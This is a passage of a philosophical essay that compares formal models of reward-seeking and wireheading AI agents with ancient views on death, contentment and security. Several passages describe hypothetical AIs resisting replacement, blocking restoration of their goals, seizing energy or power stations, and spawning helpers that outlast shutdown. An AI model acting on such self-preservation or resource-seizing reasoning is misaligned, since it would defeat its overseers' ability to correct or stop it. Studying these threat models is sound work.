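Ring and Orseau think the result applies more widely, and that real reward-seekers with access to such a box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". But the argument relies heavily on the simpleton, because the agent has a reason to survive only if being replaced would stop its rewards. The agent counts every reward that arrives, whichever program is running, so if the replacement program left the box set to 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to protect its code.

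Caring only about survival can also make an agent ignorant. In Ring and Orseau's example for Statement 5, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once a survival agent thinks it likely enough that its environment works this way, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, the agent won't find out, even if trying it would have taught the agent something that could help it survive.

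The agent that seeks correct predictions faces a harder choice. While it uses the box, it can't see what might destroy it. If it looks at the world to protect itself, it will make mistakes in predicting what it sees. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent would find the box very attractive.

According to Statement 7, the knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent. The argument is simpler for a related agent that scores 1 each time it sees something it didn't predict. The argument assumes that if this agent's code were replaced, it would see only predictable zeros, so it has to remain intact to be surprised. But remaining intact doesn't guarantee any surprises, so survival is necessary for this agent's goal but not sufficient.

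Suppose each agent can either stay in a sealed room, where nothing can harm it and nothing new ever happens, or explore, with a 2% chance of being destroyed in each period. By the formula above, the survival agent values the room at 100 and exploring at 33.6, so it stays. If 80% of what the surprise-seeker sees while exploring is unexpected, it values exploring at about 26.8 and the room at 0, so it leaves. It still has reason to avoid dangers that would teach it nothing.

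### When an agent might not mind being switched off

Everitt and colleagues think the hedonistic chess program, which rewrites its utility function to "return 1", might become a survival agent too, or might not care whether anyone shut it down. They leave open what would decide between the two outcomes. They describe the first as the worst outcome, because a program that cared only about continuing to enjoy its scores could be hard to stop. They compare it to a computer virus, which they regard as a very simple survival agent.

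Whether the program has a reason to survive depends partly on whether the steps after a shutdown still count. Its new utility function gives every history a score of 1, and in Everitt and colleagues' model histories never end. If a history continues with blank observations after someone switches the program off, those steps also score 1, so the program loses nothing. If the history stops at shutdown, there are no more steps to score, so the program has a reason to stay on.

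A program that had adopted "return 0" would be indifferent in either case. The two functions therefore lead to different behaviour only when a program compares running with not running.

Indifference to shutdown doesn't guarantee cooperation. An indifferent program has no reason either to resist being switched off or to help, so any other goal it has, however weak, could determine which it does. It might also try to stop its designers from restoring its original utility function, because it would then care about chess again and average 0.6 per step instead of 1.

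### What being dead counts as

The formula gives not existing a value of 0, but that is a choice. Suppose instead that each period of being dead counts as *d*. The advantage of staying alive over ending at once is then:

(s − d)/(1 − γ(1 − h))

An agent's reason to survive depends only on the difference between its satisfaction per period (*s*) and the value it assigns to death (*d*). A perfectly calm agent with *s* = 0 and *d* = −1 has as much reason to survive as one with *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.

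An agent may have a value for *d* that nobody chose. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeker that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.98, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.02 as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0 (Theorem 5). Such an agent therefore treats death as worth 0, even though nothing in its code represents death.

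If death counts as a reward of 0, adding the same amount to all the agent's other rewards can change whether it avoids death, though such a shift usually leaves choices unchanged. For example, if a designer subtracts 1 from rewards that ran from 0 to 1, so that they run from −1 to 0, death changes from the worst outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative and it has an option worth more than 0 (Theorem 7). If all its rewards are negative, it will choose an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available (Theorem 8). A designer can prevent this reversal by representing death explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others.

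Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an AI negative rewards as a safety measure, so that it would shut itself down once it was capable enough to be dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would be a risk in its own right. If it had a delusion box that could output 0, it might instead use the box to give itself a permanent reward of 0, and would then have no reason to shut down.

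An agent can also be wrong about the hazard. AIXI learns from what it observes, but it can't observe its own death. Each time it survives a danger, it becomes more confident that its world is safe, even though it isn't. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls towards zero, even if the true chance does not (Theorem 11). An agent that accumulates satisfaction might therefore come to value its future at nearly 100 when, at a true hazard of 2%, it is worth only 33.6. It would also stop taking precautions, because it would think it was safe. But if AIXI never goes near a cliff, it can keep believing that jumping off would kill it.

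Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should count as a chance of death. Some of an agent's hypotheses are programs that stop producing predictions, which may only mean that they contain no information about what happens next. They know of no strong argument that this usually coincides with the agent's death. They propose that the agent could instead treat the missing probability as complete ignorance and assume the worst about what follows.

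An agent's decision can depend on whether it treats the end of its interaction as death or as ignorance. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The weight on each reward starts at ½ and halves at every step. If stopping means death and counts as 0, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth ⅔. If stopping means ignorance, the worst the agent can assume is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because 1 is the lowest reward in the example. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

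### Hegesias and the place of zero

Philosophers were already arguing about where zero lies when Epicurus was teaching. Hegesias, active around 290 BC, was a Cyrenaic, a member of a school from Cyrene in North Africa that held pleasure to be the goal of life. A main source for his views is Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives in a modern translation. Hegesias thought happiness was impossible because the body suffers a great deal, the mind suffers with it, and luck often disappoints us. He concluded that wise people should aim to live without pain of body or mind, and that they do better by avoiding bad things than by choosing good ones.

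If pain counts against a life, nothing counts in its favour, and some pain always remains, then death is better than continued life (the middle row of the table). Hegesias had a reputation for drawing that conclusion. Cicero attributes to him the view that death takes us away from bad things, not good ones, and repeats a story that a king banned his lectures because of their effect on the audience.

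But Diogenes Laertius reports a more moderate view. Hegesias's followers held that life and death are each desirable in turn, and that life is an advantage to a fool but "a matter of indifference" to the wise. This view is closer to the bottom row. Perhaps they thought that a wise person, who doesn't mind whether he is rich or poor, enslaved or free, can reduce his distress almost to nothing.

The argument for the bleaker conclusion has a gap, because complete happiness may be impossible even if most days contain more good than bad. Similarly, nobody can be perfectly healthy, but most people are fairly well. To show that life contains more bad than good, Hegesias would have to show that the good things in it count for nothing or are always too small to outweigh the bad. His own school gave him little support, because the Cyrenaics thought that pleasures were real and that each was worth having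 in itself.

The Cyrenaics regarded freedom from pain as neither pleasant nor painful, and compared it to being asleep. On their scale, a calm person with no pleasures scores 0, so calm by itself gives no reason to go on living. Epicurus, by contrast, would give the same person the highest possible score.

### Epicurus on death and a complete life

Epicurus says in the *Principal Doctrines* (no. 19) that unlimited time and limited time contain an equal amount of pleasure, if we measure its limits by reason. He doesn't multiply pleasure by time, so no row of the table matches his position. The formula gives a perfectly satisfied life a value of 33.6 if it is risky and 100 if it is safe, but Epicurus would consider both lives complete.

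Epicurus's explanation is that the body takes pleasure to be unlimited and would need unlimited time to provide it (no. 20). The mind, he says, can understand that the body's needs have a limit and can stop fearing the future. It then has a complete life and no longer needs endless time. *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life* treats this idea of a complete life as the key to his views on pleasure, death and desire.

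Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, whose only goal is to see a finished house, has a reason to survive until it sees the house. After that, more time can't add to its score. Epicurus's pupils are a rough parallel, since they would also have needed time to finish their training. He tells Menoeceus that nobody is too young or too old to study philosophy, which suggests he thought it mattered whether they lived to learn it.

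Epicurus makes a separate argument about being dead in the *Letter to Menoeceus*, which Diogenes Laertius preserved. He reasons that everything good or bad for us involves awareness, and that death is the end of awareness. So death is not bad for the person who has died, and it is foolish to be distressed by the prospect. In terms of the formula, people who dread death have given *d* a large negative value, and Epicurus wants them to correct it. He says that understanding death this way makes a mortal life enjoyable by removing the longing for immortality, not by adding time.

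The same argument counts against seeking death as a relief. Epicurus complains that people sometimes shun death as the greatest of evils and sometimes choose it as a rest from the evils of life. If nobody is there to feel the rest, the dead person can't enjoy it. This objection doesn't apply to a program that compares totals, because it can rank 0 above −3.4 without predicting that it will experience the 0. But people who hope for relief usually imagine being there to feel it, which is a mistake on Epicurus's view.

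Epicurus dismissed the poet's saying that it is best never to be born, or else to die as soon as possible. He doubted that people who say this believe it, and thought it foolish if they were joking. He called life desirable.

If another year adds nothing to a complete life, it is hard to see why an Epicurean sage should avoid a fatal accident. One reason is that accidents hurt. Another is that a sage can welcome more time without needing it. Epicurus compares time to food, saying that a wise person chooses the most pleasant rather than simply the largest amount. He adds in no. 20 that the mind does not shun pleasure. So the sage would eat, see a doctor and enjoy next year if it came, without worrying beforehand about whether it would.

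This kind of calm about death is more stable than the indifference in the bottom row of the table, which disappears if the expected score moves slightly above or below zero. An Epicurean's attitude doesn't depend on such an exact balance, because he isn't adding up the periods he has left. But it requires accepting that a short but complete life lacks nothing, and many people who love their lives will not accept that.

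### Rebirth and the craving for non-existence

The Buddha rejected the wish to be annihilated for different reasons. He saw it as a craving like any other, because it starts with an unpleasant experience that someone wants to stop. It also depends on the belief that there is a self to get rid of, which Buddhists regard as false.

Rebirth also changes the sum. Suppose that each period of a life with craving scores −0.1, and that death leads straight to another such life. Dying then doesn't stop the series, so the hazard drops out of the formula:

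V = −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10

The total is −10 whether the present life is short or long, so an early death gains nothing. It may also make things worse, because Buddhists regard a human life as a rare opportunity to practise. Only ending the craving can raise the total. A person who believes in rebirth and wants to be free of suffering therefore has a strong reason to stay alive and continue training, although the same goal without rebirth seemed to give no reason to live.

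A monk who has ended his craving will not be reborn, so this reason no longer applies to him. This doesn't mean he wants to die. In verses attributed to the Buddha's disciple Sāriputta, the speaker longs for neither death nor life and waits for his time as a worker waits for his wages. Such a monk may still have reasons to live that concern other people, as the Buddha did when he chose to teach.

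### The Stoics on when to leave

The Stoics agreed with Epicurus that happiness doesn't grow with time. In their view, a virtuous person is completely happy, and ten more years of virtue would not make that person happier. Yet they judged when it is reasonable to leave life by things they considered neither good nor bad.

In Cicero's *On Ends*, Cato says that a person should normally stay alive as long as they have, or can expect, mostly things that accord with nature, such as health. If they have or expect mostly the opposite, leaving life may be appropriate. Stoics also thought a wise person might give up their life for their country or friends. This view can give a perfectly happy sage a reason to die and an unhappy fool a reason to live.

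Plutarch, a later critic of the Stoics, found it absurd to hold that someone who has everything good should end his life while someone who has everything bad should go on living. The Stoics could reply that neither person is deciding based on how happy he is. They regarded life itself as a preferred indifferent, like health. Virtue consists partly in choosing well among such things, so the sage has to consider his prospects and duties, and can't decide whether to go on living just from the fact that he is calm.

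Epictetus sometimes spoke as though death were always available to someone who finds life unbearable, but he told students who were impatient to die to wait until God released them. In another lecture he described a friend who had resolved to die for no good reason and insisted that people should stand by their decisions. Epictetus answered that people should stand only by sound decisions, and the friend was eventually persuaded to live.

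## Protection, resources and withdrawal as means to an inner state

An agent that values lasting contentment needs more than survival, because its contentment can end while it survives. A monk's old cravings may return after years of quiet, and a designer may restore the original goal of a program that had made itself easy to please. If the agent has a 1% chance of being destroyed in each period and a 1% chance of something undoing its contentment, the chance that its contentment ends in that period is 1.99%, roughly the 2% in the earlier examples.

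The agent has reason to reduce both risks, so it might guard its new desires, store supplies, learn how its own mind works, avoid upheaval and find reliable friends. How far it should go is much less obvious. Epicurus was satisfied with a garden and some friends, while some AI researchers think that a machine wanting only a steady signal could take all the usable energy on Earth.

### What a contented agent would protect

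Tomasik (2014) expects AIs to preserve their utility functions more carefully than most humans do, partly because AIs could store theirs digitally with error correction. He is writing about goals that concern the outside world, but a program that has just made itself easy to please has a similar reason to keep its new desires from changing.

People cannot lock an inner state in place. Epictetus told his pupils to keep out of the sun while their opinions were still like wax, meaning that they should be careful about spending time with people who admired the wrong things. He thought some of them should leave their home towns to get away from old habits.

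A program's most useful reserve may be a backup copy of itself. Bostrom points out that software agents may be able to duplicate themselves exactly, so they may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. This is clearest for a paperclip maximizer, since any copy of it can make paperclips. An agent with an inner-state goal wants to be content itself, so a backup helps only if the agent would count the copy's contentment as its own.

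Suppose it would, and suppose it runs two copies on separate machines, each with a 2% chance of failing in any period. If the failures are independent and the agent replaces a lost copy before the next period, the chance of losing both in the same period is 0.04%. With γ at 0.99, the value of staying alive rises from 33.6 with one copy to 96.2 with two, out of a maximum of 100. A third copy would raise it only to 99.9. One backup therefore provides most of the possible gain, as long as no single accident or angry designer can destroy both copies.

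The agent also needs to know what its contentment depends on. A man who is irritable because he sleeps badly may blame his friends and lose them, when he only had to go to bed earlier. But an agent that is already content and safe may have little use for further knowledge. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

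Someone who can rely on good advice needs to know less, which is one reason to want reliable friends. Friends can also bring food, repair things and warn of danger, although they can cause worry too.

### How a small goal can demand a lot

An agent with only a battery, a backup and a few friends would not trouble anyone else much. The worry is that it could always make itself slightly safer by getting more.

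Bostrom argues that an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet, would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe. He says it could use them to build stronger defences around that region and to work out how best to use what is inside. An agent that cared only about a register in a machine, a much smaller region, could reason in the same way.

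An agent may still have something to do after it seems to have achieved its goal. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing it cares about by checking and has nothing more valuable to do.

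*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for a failure in which an AI pursuing some goal turns most resources into infrastructure, at humanity's expense. An AI that can wirehead may easily produce the state it wants, but may still find it hard to guarantee that state for the next million years.

The argument about checking is weaker for someone who wants to be calm. The research on happiness suggested that people who keep asking whether they feel good enough tend to feel worse, so another check can make them less calm. The argument about defences doesn't have this problem if the agent can build them without becoming anxious.

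Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) turn the argument about defences into a prediction. Their agent, described earlier, learns that its reward depends on the number its camera records. According to *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, they expect the agent to try to make the camera record a 1 forever. Because it can always use more energy to reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans will damage the camera, it would compete with people for all available energy to build a fortress around it. If the agent won, people would have no energy left to live on.

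The paper relies on six assumptions. Cohen defends them in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and discusses how each might fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It can think of hypotheses about its world at least as well as a person | It might do well without trying to work out where reward comes from |
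| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly | A pessimistic agent, or one that stays close to human behaviour, might not experiment |
| It has no large bias against the idea that reward depends on the camera | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards might not consider that a computer is running the game |
| It can test the idea cheaply | An agent that cares only about the near future has less time to spare for tests |
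| If nobody can show that an achievement is impossible, the agent can probably manage it, given enough possible actions | Designers might contain the agent physically and show that it can't reach its reward |
| It can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible | AI might never become that capable |

On the first of these, Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to look for the source of reward. For example, an agent that has to play unfamiliar video games well must find out what scores points in each one. He thinks it would then try the same strategy elsewhere, a claim Turner and Byrnes would dispute.

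Cohen also considers developers who take no special care to avoid the assumptions. In his personal judgment, there is a 10% chance that all their dangerously advanced agents would happen to violate at least one assumption. He says this estimate is deliberately optimistic.

The assumptions about hypotheses, learning, bias and testing explain how an agent could come to care about its camera when its designers wanted something else. They are unnecessary for an agent that aimed at its own inner state from the start. Such an agent would build the fortress if it planned far ahead, could obtain the energy, and always gained enough by using that energy.

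Turning the agent off might not help. Cohen suggests that before anyone noticed a problem, the agent could create a helper to gain power and protect the agent's reward. If people then turned off the original agent, the helper would keep protecting that reward, even if the original's computer was no longer running.

Less capable wireheads would probably withdraw from the world because they don't foresee what could end their satisfaction. Tomasik imagines a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever and accomplishes little else. He also notes that a simple learner that never gets bored may keep using one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. An agent that foresaw the light going out would have reason to leave the bulb long enough to secure the electricity supply.

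### What protection is worth

How much protection an agent should want depends on how much satisfaction it loses by protecting itself. Suppose each measure that halves the hazard also reduces the agent's satisfaction in every period from then on, because the agent has locks to maintain, property to manage or neighbours to argue with. The value of staying alive is *s*/(1 − γ(1 − *h*)), as before. Reducing the hazard from 2% to 1% lowers the denominator from 0.0298 to 0.0199, a fall of about 33%, so the agent breaks even if its satisfaction falls by the same proportion.

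| Reduction in hazard | Most satisfaction worth giving up, γ = 0.99 | Most satisfaction worth giving up, no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 33% | 50% |
| 1% to 0.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5% to 0.25% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.25% to 0.125% | 10% | 50% |

Each percentage is a share of the satisfaction the agent has left at that stage. Without discounting, the value is *s*/*h*, the satisfaction per period multiplied by the number of periods the agent can expect. Halving the hazard doubles that number, so it is always worth giving up as much as half of the remaining satisfaction to do so.

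The next table shows what happens if protection is free and if each halving costs 20% of the remaining satisfaction.

| Hazard | Value if protection is free, γ = 0.99 | Value if each halving costs 20%, γ = 0.99 | Value if each halving costs 20%, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33.6 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 40.2 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 66.9 | 42.8 | 128 |
| 0.25% | 80.2 | 41.0 | 205 |
| 0.125% | 89.0 | 36.4 | 328 |

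With discounting, if each halving of the hazard lowers satisfaction by 20%, the agent does best to stop at a hazard of 0.5%, when it still has 64% of its original satisfaction. Someone whose calm suffers more from effort and ownership would stop sooner, and at a 40% reduction per halving they would not make even the first. If effort does not affect the signal, the agent gains from every halving, although the gains eventually become tiny.

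If each halving of its risk takes away 20% of its remaining satisfaction, an agent that doesn't discount the future will always choose another halving. After ten, it can expect to last 51,200 periods, but with only 11% of its original satisfaction in each. The agent is a little like a miser who protects a fortune he never enjoys, though by its own standard it has made no mistake.

All this assumes that protection takes continuing effort, but some kinds might take effort only once. Bostrom thinks that a sufficiently advanced AI could colonise much of the universe by building and launching a single self-replicating probe. So even an agent that hates effort might expand if it could hand over the work and forget about it. Its love of calm would stop it only if owning things and depending on helpers also disturbed it, as they do when a rich man lies awake wondering whether his steward is honest.

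### Discounting, foresight and having enough

Bostrom argues that discounting need not end an agent's pursuit of resources, because the agent discounts future costs as well as future benefits. If it is worth launching a probe today to gain resources next year, it may be equally worth launching one a million years from now. Discounting makes the cost and gain of the later launch negligible today, but it shrinks both by the same factor, so the gain still exceeds the cost.

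Bostrom's point is compatible with the tables. Discounting limits how much satisfaction an agent should give up for safety at any one time, but it doesn't set a date after which more safety has no value. The agent that stopped reducing its hazard at 0.5% would resume if a new invention let it halve the hazard by giving up 10% of its satisfaction instead of 20%.

A more serious difficulty is that getting resources can be dangerous. Suppose an agent could try to seize a power station. If it succeeds, its hazard falls to 0.1% and its future is worth 91.0, but if it fails, its opponents destroy it. If the agent now faces a 2% hazard, its current future is worth only 33.6, so it should try if its chance of success is above about 37%. If it now faces a 0.5% hazard, its current future is worth 66.9, so it needs a chance above about 74%. An agent that is already fairly safe therefore has less reason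 to fight, and threatening it could increase that reason. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne largely avoid this difficulty by assuming that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably win.

The agent may also misjudge the risks. Like AIXI, it may conclude that it is safe because it has survived so far, and build too few defences. Or it may build defences that turn out to be dangerous. Bostrom allows that even an agent in control of the whole world might avoid some technologies if it wasn't sure it would remain stable, since they could make a breakdown worse.

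An agent can also stop adding protection if it only wants a good enough chance of success. If it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of keeping it content for 100 periods, the program with two independent copies doesn't need a third, because its chance is already 96%. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes something similar for paperclips, letting the AI settle for being between 89% and 95% certain and limiting its energy and space. The commenter adds that Bostrom considers such proposals at length and thinks it would still be extremely difficult to constrain the AI. One problem is that a plan to build a fortress would also pass the 95% test. The agent could choose a more modest plan, but it would need a further preference, such as a dislike of trouble, to make sure that it did.

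### How much the general arguments prove

Gallow doubts that we can predict much about an agent from the fact that something would be useful to it. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he doesn't want the money more than the time it would take. An agent therefore has to weigh the gain from having something against what it would give up to get it and the chance of failing. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

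People sometimes reply that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that it would collect them anyway. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This applies to an agent that wants to be undisturbed. It might be intelligent enough to build a power station in an afternoon, but if it disliked having a power station to worry about, its intelligence wouldn't remove that cost.

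Gallow asks whether an agent with randomly assigned desires is more likely to make certain choices than if it picked at random (a 25% chance for each of four options). Besides the bias towards preserving its desires, he finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards those that allow more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence.

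An agent that wants lasting contentment does not have random desires, so we can say more about it than Gallow's method allows. It has reason to survive and to leave little to chance, at least where chance threatens its contentment. But it may not want more choices later. Gallow notes that more options take longer to consider and can cause resentment in people who have fewer, and both would bother an agent that wants peace.

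In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Most people want some money, a few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

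Thorstad also objects that in the formal models, AI is clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or care about reasons not to. The models provide little information about what designers will choose to build, and he argues that a model should show that a danger would remain after easy technical fixes.

These objections help us judge how likely a catastrophe is, but they are less reassuring about an agent that really does care only about its own inner state. By definition, such an agent has no concern for fairness to keep it from robbing the bank. It would refrain only if robbery threatened its contentment, for example by making it afraid of the police. Thorstad's point therefore gives us reason to ask why anyone would build such an agent, or why training would produce one, but no reason to think the agent would be harmless.

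A machine that has reached the inner state it wants could seek some power without seeking all of it, whether or not it has scruples. A backup and a locked door could provide most of the safety it can use. It would take over the world for the small remainder only if that extra safety outweighed the drawbacks of a takeover.

### Security in the Garden

Epicurus treated this problem mainly as one of protection from other people. He says in the *Principal Doctrines* (no. 6) that any means of getting it is a natural good. In no. 7, he considers people who seek fame because they think it will make them safe. They have got what they naturally wanted only if it does, and otherwise they have failed by their own standard, however famous they are.

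Epicurus did not object to power and wealth as such. In Principal Doctrine 14, he grants that they can provide some security, but holds that the purest security comes from a quiet life away from the crowd. In the tables' terms, fame has a high cost and may increase the hazard because it attracts rivals. A quiet life reduces the hazard by giving others less reason to notice you, and an Epicurean would enjoy it anyway.

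Friendship is even more worthwhile. Epicurus says in no. 28 that nothing does more for our security, and in no. 40 that people who were most secure from their neighbours lived together most pleasantly. In the *Vatican Sayings* he says that we need our friends' help less than we need the confidence that they would help us. The tables rest on the assumption that protection reduces satisfaction, but confidence in one's friends adds to it, so an Epicurean has no reason to limit friendships until they cause trouble.

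Epicurus could live on bread and water partly because he owned the Garden and other people did some of the work. Diogenes Laertius, who preserves Epicurus's will, reports that Epicurus bought the Garden for 80 minas (8,000 drachmas) and that Epicureans expected a wise person to look after property and plan for the future. The will leaves the estate to two trustees on condition that they let his successor Hermarchus and the other philosophers live and study there. It also sets aside income for the school's gatherings, provides for the children of two dead friends, and frees four slaves.

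Most of these provisions took effect after his death, when he expected to feel nothing. He made them either because thinking about them comforted him while he was alive, or because he cared about his friends and their children for their own sake, as some of his remarks on friendship suggest.

Seneca was rich, and in *Of a Happy Life* he imagines a critic asking why his country estate produces more than he needs, why his wine is older than he is, and why his wife's earrings cost as much as a house. He replies that a wise man doesn't love wealth but would rather have it, and that it gives him more opportunities to be generous. He says that if he lost his money, he would lose nothing else.

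If that is true, having money doesn't disturb his peace of mind, so peace of mind gives him no reason to stop acquiring it. Seneca does say that a philosopher's wealth must not come from robbery or bloodshed, but that limit comes from justice, which a Stoic also wants. A machine that wanted only its signal, and whose signal was equally unaffected by ownership, would have no such limit.

The money did not make Seneca safe either. According to the historian Tacitus, he offered to return his fortune to the emperor Nero, who refused it, and three years later Nero ordered him to kill himself for his alleged part in a plot.

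Buddhist monks traditionally depend on four requisites: robes, food, shelter and medicine. The early monastic code forbids them to accept money or keep food overnight, and lets them store certain medicines, such as honey and ghee, for only seven days. These rules leave a monk with almost no reserves of his own. In practice he depends on the goodwill of the lay people who feed him each morning, so he has reason to behave well towards them.

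Monasteries could become rich even where individual monks owned little. In medieval China, some monasteries held large estates, ran mills and lent money at interest. Donors gave land to earn religious merit, and a monastery had to maintain its buildings and teaching long after individual monks died. This wealth provided some security but also attracted the government's attention. In 845 the emperor Wuzong confiscated monastic land and, by his government's count, closed about 4,600 monasteries and returned some 260,000 monks and nuns to lay life.

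### The dark room

If possessions attract trouble, an agent that wants to be undisturbed might do better to deal with the world as little as possible. Neuroscientists have discussed an extreme version of this idea because of Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which living things act, roughly, to minimise surprise. Critics asked why animals don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, since nothing there would surprise them. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does something very similar with its delusion box.

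*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The usual reply to the critics, set out in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. Evolution and experience have led animals to expect, for instance, enough water and sugar, so most would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room, however monotonous it was.

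In information theory, the surprise of an observation is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent's model gives it. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 95% to light during waking hours and 5% to darkness. An hour of light then has a surprise of 0.07 bits, and an hour of darkness has 4.3 bits. A bat with the opposite expectations would have the opposite figures. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise says that a human doesn't expect to stay in a dark room for long, although a bat might.

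The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith was not persuaded that this is all there is to perception and action. In a passage that *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes and disputes, he says that staying in a dark room really would smooth things out, and that its limited appeal shows that "there's more to life than that." The book again replies that we have to ask what would surprise a particular species or individual.

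That reply explains why people leave the room, but it uses expectations to explain much of what we usually explain by desires. We ordinarily say that a thirsty woman goes to the kitchen because she wants water, not because she predicted that she wouldn't be thirsty. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* is more explicit about the role of desires. It adds "prior preferences" to the model and shows that what counts as minimising free energy depends on whether the agent has them.

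It also matters whether the agent can change its expectations. After a month in the room, a person might come to expect darkness and no longer find it surprising. They would not get used to having no water, because the expectation of having water is built far more deeply into the body. A program that could rewrite all its expectations might not be surprised by the room, an empty battery, or anything else that happened to it. So Friston and colleagues' reply works best for creatures like us, whose most important expectations are hard to change.

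In certain Tibetan Buddhist traditions, experienced meditators choose to spend weeks in complete darkness as part of their training. They need a well-sealed room, a teacher who knows what the darkness may do to them, and an attendant outside who brings food.
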